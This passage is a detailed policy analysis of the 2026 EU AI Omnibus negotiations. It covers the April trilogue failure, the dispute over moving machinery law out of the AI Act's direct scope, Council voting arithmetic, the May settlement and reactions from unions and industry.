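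| Extra time for existing generative AI systems to mark their output as artificial | Until 2 February 2027 | Until 2 November 2026 | Three months |
| Deadline for each country to set up a regulatory sandbox | 2 December 2027 | Well before the high-risk rules apply | Some months, with the ambassadors willing to move |

Reports conflict most about the nudifier ban. The Next Web wrote that Parliament and the Council had already agreed on it, while Table.Media named its details as one of the two main points of contention. Both are partly right. The two sides had agreed well before the session that the ban should cover sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, but they kept rewriting the text, and Parliament got the Council to drop a clause that would have exempted users whose conduct already fell under certain criminal laws.

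By 30 April the negotiators had a preliminary agreement on everything except the definition of "intimate parts" in a recital. The draft still had square brackets around the wording on whether buttocks and breasts had to be "fully exposed" and whether showing part of an intimate area was enough. The definition matters to people whose pictures have been manipulated, but negotiators do not usually let a whole law fail over a gap like this.

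The presidency had already simplified the text on the AI Office's powers and considered the only remaining difference to be whether the office alone could act. If a company built a chatbot on its own general-purpose model and the chatbot broke the rules, the Council's text would let a national authority ask the AI Office to look into it, but not take over if the office did nothing. Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in, and the presidency warned that this would require further work on how national and EU action would fit together.

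None of these topics explains the failure. After the session, the presidency asked the ambassadors for more room to negotiate on only two of the five, the nudifier ban and products, and it already had a text for the ban. A European source told Agence Europe that the positions were "not that far apart" on everything except products.

### Who was on which side

In Foo's report for Reuters, people with direct knowledge of the negotiations blamed the insistence of "some countries and some lawmakers" on exempting industries that already have sectoral rules. Most other accounts set Parliament against the Council, and Casovan adds the Commission to the Council's side. These accounts are compatible, because the others describe the institutions' formal positions, while Reuters describes the people who were pushing for the exemption, some of whom were on the Council's side.

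The two institutions were not equally divided, though. In the Council, Germany was the only government reported by name as backing Parliament, and Conventus Law describes it as supporting the transfer of "some or all" of the products. Finland had shown interest in the idea in February and may have been sympathetic. But if opposition on 22 April was nearly unanimous, Germany had very few allies by then.

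Parliament was split much more evenly. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted the exemption, and heise online, drawing on Politico, lists the Greens and the Social Democrats among those who resisted it. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who helped negotiate the original AI Act, told reporters that a complete move would break the act's common framework into "twelve separate compliance logics" and that Parliament should explore alternatives with the Council. McNamara, the liberal co-rapporteur, had also voiced doubts, so several of Parliament's negotiators were defending a demand they did not want.

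This division may explain why a deal briefly seemed close. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for the Greens alongside van Sparrentak, says in Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* that her group "showed openness, as the Council did", while the EPP and part of the liberal Renew group held out. If her account is right, the presidency may have heard from several groups that the package was acceptable and taken this for Parliament's answer. This is an inference. It is also possible that there is a simpler explanation, and tired negotiators mistook a pause for agreement.

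The accounts conflict on who proposed to stop. According to the note of 30 April, Parliament did. According to Greens/EFA, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen suggested a two-week break after the EPP's rapporteur had been delaying for hours. Both sources have an interest in their version, since the presidency wanted the ambassadors to see that it had done its part and the Greens wanted to show that the Commission had not been an honest broker. Both accounts could be true if Virkkunen suggested the break and Kokalari then proposed it for Parliament. The Council's version deserves slightly more weight because its readers included governments that could check it with people who had attended.

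The Greens also alleged that the EPP had acted on orders from Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission. Merz had openly campaigned for the exemption, so his influence on German members is plausible. No document or independent report supports the claim about von der Leyen, which is hard to reconcile with Casovan's account of the Commission's position.

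The date of the next meeting was unclear at first. *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments* (Foo and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a break of about two weeks, while heise online and CADE's *EU legislators fail to agree on delay to AI Act* cited Politico's report that no date had been set. By 30 April the presidency had scheduled the meeting for 6 May, eight days after the failed session.

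### Why the compromise offers were not enough

On 17 April the presidency had put four options to the ambassadors, each going further towards Parliament:

- **Option A** was a package of five changes, among them the power to switch off AI Act requirements that sectoral law already matches, guidelines on combining procedures, and a narrower definition of a safety component.
- **Option B** added a request for standards that would cover the AI Act and a sectoral law together.
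- **Option C** instead added a clause to Article 6 on which risks count when a product is classified, aimed mainly at machinery and radio equipment.
- **Option D** combined Option C with the transfer of some laws to Section B, for example the Machinery Regulation.

The presidency's package that night had six elements. It amounted to Options B and C combined, with a rewritten version of the clause on classification. The presidency had offered nearly everything on its list except the transfer of a law, the only item that would have given Parliament part of what it had voted for.

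The presidency called the package "very generous" and believed it met all of Parliament's concerns. Manufacturers would have agreed or disagreed depending on what they made. The maker of the robot vision system in the earlier example would have gained little, as the table shows.

| Element of the package | Effect for the maker of the vision system | When |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission may limit AI Act requirements where sectoral law protects people at least as well | Possible relief from the rules on human oversight and accuracy, but not from those on training data, which machinery law lacks | No deadline |
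| Guidelines on combining procedures | Clearer instructions, with the same duties | By 1 August 2027 |
| No need to identify risks that the system manifestly does not pose | A shorter risk analysis, without irrelevant fundamental rights | With the high-risk rules |
| Free choice among the assessment procedures that sectoral law offers | None if the system keeps learning, because machinery law requires a notified body anyway | With the high-risk rules |
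| Standards for both laws together | One document to follow instead of two | "Without undue delay" |
| Fewer AI systems classed as high-risk | None, because the system exists to prevent injury | With the high-risk rules |

The last element would have helped other companies much more, such as makers of radio products that need an outside assessment only because of interference, or makers of software used solely for convenience or efficiency. But to stop companies from relabelling risky systems, the presidency added that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety remains a safety component, whatever its maker calls it. Software that times the closing of lift doors, for example, could not have been reclassified as an efficiency feature.

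Parliament did not publish its reasons for refusing. The best clue is in the options that the presidency drew up two days later, which presumably responded to what it had heard:

- **Option A** was the six-element package with no additions.
- **Option B** added a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission to adopt the acts limiting the AI Act's requirements, and let those acts cover quality management systems under Article 17.
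- **Option C** extended the acts further, to all the duties in Articles 17 to 25, which bind providers and other companies in the supply chain.
- **Option D** was the transfer of the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

If these additions reflect Parliament's objections, its negotiators disliked that the Commission had no deadline for using the switch-off power and that the power covered only the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Without a deadline, manufacturers could not have relied on getting any relief before the rules applied in August 2028. Parliament's own text would also have freed them from the act's quality management rules.

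Parliament also had an institutional reason for caution. The switch-off would have worked through implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. Parliament can comment on these acts but cannot veto them, whereas it can veto the delegated acts that its own amendments relied on. By accepting the switch-off, Parliament would have given up a change written into law in return for a promise that the Commission and the governments could later interpret narrowly. How much this affected the talks that night can only be inferred.

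By late April, Parliament may already have been willing to accept less than its full demand. On 17 April the presidency described the demand as the transfer of all the laws in Section A, but in its note of 30 April it wrote "all or some". This change suggests that the EPP had signalled interest in a partial transfer, such as the one Germany publicly recommended that same day. The deal of 7 May, which moved only machinery, fits this reading. On that reading, the obstacle in April was more whether to move even one law than whether to move all twelve.

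### The votes needed in the Council

The Council adopts a law of this kind by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A text can be blocked by four or more states with over 35% of the population, or by any 13 states, because fewer than 15 would then remain in favour. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

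The seven opponents that Agence Europe named (Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary) had about 99 million of the EU's 450 million inhabitants in January 2025, according to Eurostat.

| Group of states | Share of EU population (approximate) | Could it block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The seven named opponents | 22% | No |
| The seven and Poland | 30% | No |
| The seven and Italy | 35% | Borderline |
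| The seven and France | 37% | Yes |
| Germany | 19% | No |

The seven listed countries are only those whose opposition a news agency could confirm. The near unanimous opposition of 22 April must have included many more, so the presidency had no realistic chance of getting 15 states to support Parliament's amendment, which would have emptied Section A.

However, the ambassadors were stating preferences on 22 April, and governments can change their preferences when the alternative is no law. The presidency evidently thought some could, because it asked governments about machinery again eight days later.

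By the same arithmetic, Germany was in a weak position inside the Council. To block a deal that left Section A intact, it would have needed at least three other states with a further 16% of the population between them. Only the liberal and centre-right members who held out in Parliament could stop such a deal. This may be why the fight took place mainly in the trilogue, even though Germany's government belonged to the Council, which was negotiating opposite Parliament.

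The Commission could have made Parliament's amendment even harder to adopt. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council may amend a Commission proposal only by unanimity, except in conciliation, the last stage of a long legislative procedure. The Commission normally avoids this problem by changing its proposal to match what Parliament and the Council have agreed. If it had refused to do so for Annex I, Spain or any other single government could have blocked the change. Leaving Annex I unchanged carried no such risk, because the Commission had not proposed changing it.

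Article 293 gave the Commission a strong position in theory, because it could force the Council to be unanimous, but there is no public sign that Virkkunen threatened to use this power. Using it would have made it harder to reach the deal she had publicly said she was confident of. The opposition among governments is enough to explain the outcome.

### Talk of an alternative majority in Parliament

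Many observers asked whether the EPP would look for what Casovan called an "alternative majority". Parliament's centrist majority usually consists of the EPP, the Social Democrats and the liberals, often with the Greens. But since the 2024 election, the EPP and the groups to its right have together held slightly more than half the seats, so the EPP can threaten to pass a text without its usual partners.

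Parliament's mandate, which included the exemption, had the support of 569 members, so the EPP did not need the far right to get the exemption in. A majority with the far right became relevant once the Social Democrats and Greens were ready to give the exemption up. If the EPP had relied on its usual coalition with them, it would have been under pressure to join them in accepting the Council's package. With other votes available, it could refuse. Greens/EFA claim that this happened on 28 April, but nobody voted that night, and the claim relies on the word of the EPP's opponents.

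An alternative majority of the EPP and the groups to its right could block a deal more easily than it could produce one. Even if it had won a vote in Parliament, the Council would still have had to accept the text. If the Council had rejected it, the law would have gone to a second reading, where Parliament would have had three months just to respond to the Council's position. The process could hardly have ended before 2 August. The threat was therefore much more useful for getting a better offer within a few weeks than for passing Amendment 44 as it stood.

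### The deadline of 2 August

When the talks failed, 96 days remained before the first high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* had set out a timetable that assumed a deal on 28 April, followed by Parliament's approval in May, the Council's in June and publication in July. The AI Omnibus was to enter into force on the third day after publication, so it had to appear in the Official Journal by 30 July to be in force by 2 August.

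Missing the date would have had different consequences for different companies:

- New recruitment, credit scoring and other Annex III systems would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, before the standards for doing so existed. Most systems already on sale would have been exempt until their makers changed the design significantly.
- Providers of existing generative AI systems would have lost the extra three or six months for marking artificial content.
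- Member states would still have been obliged to open their regulatory sandboxes by 2 August 2026.
- Makers of AI in machines, toys and medical devices would have had until 2 August 2027.

Several reports missed the last point. Computerworld, for instance, wrote that the high-risk obligations would all apply on 2 August. It also quoted Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who said that nobody could enforce the rules in countries that had not yet appointed authorities. She added that governments could appoint them quickly, so companies should not rely on a lack of enforcement. Oliver Belitz gave stricter advice in Conventus Law, writing that companies that had paused their preparations in late 2025 had to restart at once and treat any postponement as a bonus.

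The deadline put less pressure on those holding out than on everyone else. A robot maker would have lost nothing in August 2026 if the talks had dragged on, and might have gained an exemption. The trade associations' reactions fit this pattern. DOT Europe urged negotiators to resume talks quickly, while the head of DIGITALEUROPE, which wanted the exemption, told the IAPP that the delay showed democracy "working as it should". She also said that getting the act right could avoid up to €31 billion in unnecessary compliance costs, which is far more than any of the Commission's estimates for the AI Act.

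A dispute about machines held up the rules on recruitment software because, by custom though not by law, nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. In April 2025 the EU had postponed its corporate sustainability reporting rules through a short separate law while it went on negotiating their content, but in that case the Commission had proposed the postponement separately from the start. Splitting the AI Omnibus in the same way would have deprived the EPP of its best means of pressure, since the governments wanted the delay and would have had little reason to discuss Annex I once they had it.

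The Council used the deadline too. Its presidency could hope that Parliament would not sacrifice the whole package, including the popular ban on nudifier apps, for the sake of product makers. Gregorová and other Greens publicly accused the EPP of risking this. Each side could therefore expect the other to give way first, and neither had to test that expectation on 28 April because there was still time for one more meeting. After the session planned for 6 May, 88 days would remain for two formal approvals, legal checks and publication, leaving little room for a third failure.

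## The settlement of 7 May 2026 and what it left undecided

The negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal early on 7 May, after about nine hours. The deal moved the machinery law to Section B. The other eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices, stayed in Section A, with several kinds of relief for the manufacturers they cover.

The final text suggests how the two sides reached agreement. It contains the main elements of all four options the presidency had drawn up on 30 April, and it replaces the implementing acts in the presidency's offer with delegated acts, which Parliament can veto. The ambassadors, who had almost unanimously opposed any transfer on 22 April, confirmed the deal on 13 May, according to the Council note *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

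Machinery was probably the easiest law for governments to give up. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, had asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law. They had not asked for a transfer, but even Spain had accepted that machinery needed attention. The article also reports that the EPP wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors, so the EPP got much less than it wanted.

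The other topics also ended in compromises. Providers of existing generative AI systems have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, one month later than Parliament wanted and two months earlier than the Council wanted. Member states must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but it must tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on a request. This exclusive power does not cover AI in Annex I products, so a toy maker that builds a talking doll on its own model still answers to national authorities.

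### The four changes for products

| Change | Where it came from | What the final law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery moves to Section B | Parliament's demand for all twelve laws, cut to one | AI requirements added to machinery law by delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| The Commission may limit AI Act duties for Section A products | The presidency's April offer, widened towards Parliament's position | Delegated acts due by 2 August 2027 |
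| A clearer definition of a safety component | The presidency's April offer | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Guidelines on complying with both laws | The Council's mandate | Due by 1 August 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation is now in Section B, but on stricter terms than the eight laws already there. For those laws, the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account. For machinery, the Commission must add AI requirements to the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, and these additions must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the "relevant" parts of Articles 8 to 15, 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting serious incidents) of the AI Act.

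The amendment Parliament adopted in March would have carried over only Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, so machine makers could end up with more AI duties under the final law. Parliament also wanted to forbid the Commission from going beyond the act, while the final law requires a level of protection "consistent with" it. But the final law depends on the Commission to write the requirements, which Parliament's "deemed" clause did not.

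The law does not settle how much protection of fundamental rights will remain after the transfer. The Commission must take into account the AI Act's objectives, which include protecting fundamental rights, but it will do so by writing health and safety requirements. For example, it could reasonably include or leave out a rule against robots slowing down more than necessary around wheelchair users.

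New Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit the AI Act duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products that stay in Section A, where sectoral law gives equal or higher protection and overall protection does not fall. The range of duties and the deadline both go beyond the presidency's April offer.

The new power will probably help makers of medical devices most, because device law already has close equivalents of the AI Act's rules on risk management and accuracy. Toy makers can expect little help, since toy law leaves the hazards of AI to the AI Act. Hospitals and other users get no relief. Their main duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee a high-risk device, are in Article 26, which the new power does not cover.

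**Safety components.** A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control does not qualify. However, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, because the law keeps that as a separate test.

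The new definition does not affect software that is itself a medical device, because Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product as well as AI that is a safety component of one. Diagnostic software that needs a notified body under device law therefore remains high-risk even when a doctor makes the final decision. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that the law relaxes requirements for systems that support decisions, which is misleading for such software.

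The exclusion for radio products that need outside assessment only because of interference is in new Article 6(1c).

The Commission must issue guidelines explaining how manufacturers can combine the AI Act's procedures with those they already use. The guidelines will create no new rights, but they could help small companies that did not trust their own reading of the act. They are due one day before the delegated acts on limiting duties, so the Commission will have to prepare the two together to avoid describing duties it is about to remove.

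The law also clarifies which assessment applies when a product is high-risk in two ways. If software that prioritises emergency patients falls under both device law and Annex III, its maker must follow the device procedure. The law is less clear about when the duties start. The Annex III rules apply from 2 December 2027 and the product rules eight months later, so a cautious maker would prepare for the earlier date.

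### Two explanations of the overlap

Each side seems to have got its own explanation into the law. In recital 37, the European Parliament and Council deny that the AI Act duplicates the product laws. The recital closely follows the presidency's note of 17 April, including its list of the ways AI can fail. In recital 42, they accept that overlaps with machinery law may arise, which reflects Parliament's argument.

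The two statements are compatible if the laws deal with different risks but require some of the same work, such as two similar risk assessments. But the combined procedures recommended in recital 37 could remove that duplication without a transfer. The legislators therefore needed another reason for moving machinery. In recital 42 they cite only "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", without explaining what is specific about it.

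A better reason would have been that the Machinery Regulation already has rules on machine learning, which would explain why machinery moved and toys did not. This reason works less well for medical devices. The better argument for keeping them in Section A concerns bias and patients' rights, which recital 42 does not mention. Device makers can fairly ask why the argument about overlap should apply only to machinery.

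### What the robot's maker must do now

The camera system that stops a factory robot when someone comes near is still high-risk, because Article 6(1) also applies to Section B products, but its maker's duties now come from machinery law. In the table, the system is assumed, as before, to keep learning in use and to be built into the robot.

| Period | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006 |
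| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including assessment by a notified body, the ability to correct the system and a year of data on its safety decisions |
| By 2 August 2028 | The same, plus the AI requirements that the Commission adds |
| No date | The AI Act's own high-risk duties and fines |

EUROGIP describes the main benefit as avoiding separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and the whole machine under machinery law. That overstates the gain for a company that builds both the component and the machine, because the 2024 act already made the AI requirements part of the machinery assessment. A clearer benefit is that the maker no longer needs a notified body designated under the AI Act. The new list of codes for those bodies has no entry for machinery.

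The AI Act's quality management rules, set out in Article 17, no longer apply directly to the maker. But it can rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own, so the quality management standard EN 18286 may still be useful. The maker does not yet know how closely the machinery version of the rules will follow Article 17.

The robot's maker is worse off than a lift maker when it comes to testing. Companies with Section A products may now test high-risk AI in real conditions before selling it, under safeguards set out in the act. For Section B products, each country decides whether to allow such tests and must adopt its own framework before they can begin. The robot's maker might therefore be able to run a trial in one country's factories but not in another's.

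Companies would be wise to start documenting their training images now. A company that trains a model in 2027 and wants to sell it in 2029 may have to show where the images came from and what they covered. Reconstructing these records later is much harder than keeping them from the start.

The rules for models already on sale are also uncertain. For products under Section A, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lift maker can therefore include this exemption in its plans, but the robot's maker will have to see whether the delegated acts contain a similar one.

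### Approval and entry into force

Parliament's two lead committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's announcement. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), which lists the votes by member, has the same totals.

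Support had fallen by 146 votes since Parliament adopted its mandate in March, while abstentions rose by 151 and votes against by only 12. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus: A Vote Less Consensus-Driven Than It Seems*, reports that the Patriots for Europe, a group to the right of the EPP, refused to support the compromise. French liberals largely abstained, and French Socialists voted against the deal in the decisive vote. The deal therefore lost support on both sides of the centre and did not pass through the alliance with the far right that some observers had expected in April.

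The Council gave final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

### Trade unions and the gap for workers

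Trade unions criticised the deal most sharply. The day after it was reached, industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, called it "a dangerous turning point" and blamed industrial lobbying. It pointed out that the 2023 negotiations on the Machinery Regulation had already cut the number of categories needing outside assessment from 25 to six. The cut was smaller in practice, because makers of the other listed products still need assessment by a notified body unless they follow standards.

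Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), made the case in more detail in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and nobody can later find out whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the deal leaves such machines without equivalent AI rules for two years.

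That gap comes from the one-year postponement, which both Parliament and the Council supported, and not from the transfer. Under the new timetable, the AI Act's duties would not have applied to any product before 2 August 2028, and lift users have to wait just as long as forklift drivers. Ståhl and Romani also overstate the difference when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. It has rules on self-evolving systems and on cybersecurity, although a forklift maker whose model no longer learns might escape some of them.

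Their argument is much stronger for the period after August 2028. If the Commission is late, lift makers will still have to meet the AI Act's requirements, but machine makers will have no corresponding duties until the delegated acts apply. The law has no fallback. Parliament or a government could sue the Commission for failing to act, but that would not protect anyone in the meantime.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI by 2 February 2026, but ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* shows that it was still consulting on a draft after that date. This gives some reason for concern about the machinery deadline, though a binding deadline is still better than the open-ended instruction in the older Section B laws.

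Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, and Article 26 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into delegated acts. National labour law may require consultation anyway, but the rules vary by country.

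Ståhl and Romani warn that any further narrowing of the definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The present definition clearly includes it, because an emergency brake exists to prevent injury and its failure endangers people. In a later statement on humanoid robots, industriAll Europe wrongly warned that machinery had lost its automatic classification as high-risk. Machinery lost the direct duties but kept the classification.

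### Critics who wanted more change

Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that the AI Act's problems lie in its design. Companies that could not comply because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. She also doubts that the single assessment will work in practice, because few notified bodies are competent under all the laws involved.

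Her criticism fits Section A well, where a toy maker has an extra year, a promise of guidelines and perhaps some relief from duties, but still needs standards and assessors that may not be ready. The criticism fits machinery less well, because moving a law between sections changes which duties apply, who checks them and which penalties follow. Raposo does not discuss that move, but she argues that a standard written for all sectors may be nearly meaningless in some of them, which supports the sectoral approach the legislators chose for machines.

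Her concern about standards is also a reason to support the joint standards that the Commission must request, which can cover machinery law too. If those standards arrive well before August 2028, much of her criticism will no longer apply.

Industry was not satisfied either. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies found the EU's wider digital deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. The deal is awkward for manufacturers left in Section A because legislators accepted the argument about overlap for one sector and gave the others a procedure instead. Those manufacturers will not know how much the procedure helps them until the Commission decides which duties to limit.

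The part of the deal on products mainly benefits machine builders, many of them small. That makes it hard to see this part as a concession to Big Tech, though *The EU simplified its toughest AI law* (Kiorri, 2026) notes that some critics see the deal that way.

### Where the dispute continues

By August 2026, according to Ståhl and Romani, the Commission had launched a proposal to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Parliament and the Council will each have two months to object to the delegated act, and either can extend that period by two months. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission should adopt the act by the start of April 2028. That would leave manufacturers only four months to prepare, so unions and industry both have good reason to want the act adopted much earlier.

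The acts limiting duties in Section A have a longer objection period of three months, which can also be doubled. If the Commission adopts them on the last permitted day, they might not enter into force until February 2028. All the AI Act's duties would apply until the Commission limited them, so a delay would have the opposite effect from a delay on machinery. Manufacturers covered by Section A will therefore press for quick adoption, while unions and consumer groups have more reason to worry about what the acts contain.

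Medical devices could move to Section B next under the Commission's proposal of December 2025. Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) pointed out in January that this conflicted with the AI Omnibus, which left devices under the AI Act's conformity assessment. The law of July 2026 keeps devices in Section A and names the two device regulations as examples of laws under which notified bodies could use a single application.

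The revision is a separate proposal that both Parliament and the Council must approve, so device makers have to prepare for the AI Act while legislators consider removing devices from its direct application. Notified bodies that assess devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and that effort would be largely wasted if devices moved to Section B soon afterwards.

If legislators do move medical devices to Section B, they will have to choose between the open-ended terms of the older Section B laws and the terms for machinery, which set defined requirements and a fixed date. The machinery terms would answer much of the presidency's objection that a transfer leaves a gap, provided the Commission meets its deadline for machines. Legislators would have to address hospitals' duties separately, because the machinery terms do not carry over the duties of users.

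CEN-CENELEC's *Don’t Stop Me Now* describes calls from some industry associations to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules until the end of 2027 and to defer its assessment rules for AI. ETUC opposes both. The amending law left the regulation's start date of 20 January 2027 unchanged. A postponement would weaken the argument for moving machinery to Section B, because until August 2028 the regulation's own AI rules are workers' main protection against AI failures in machines.
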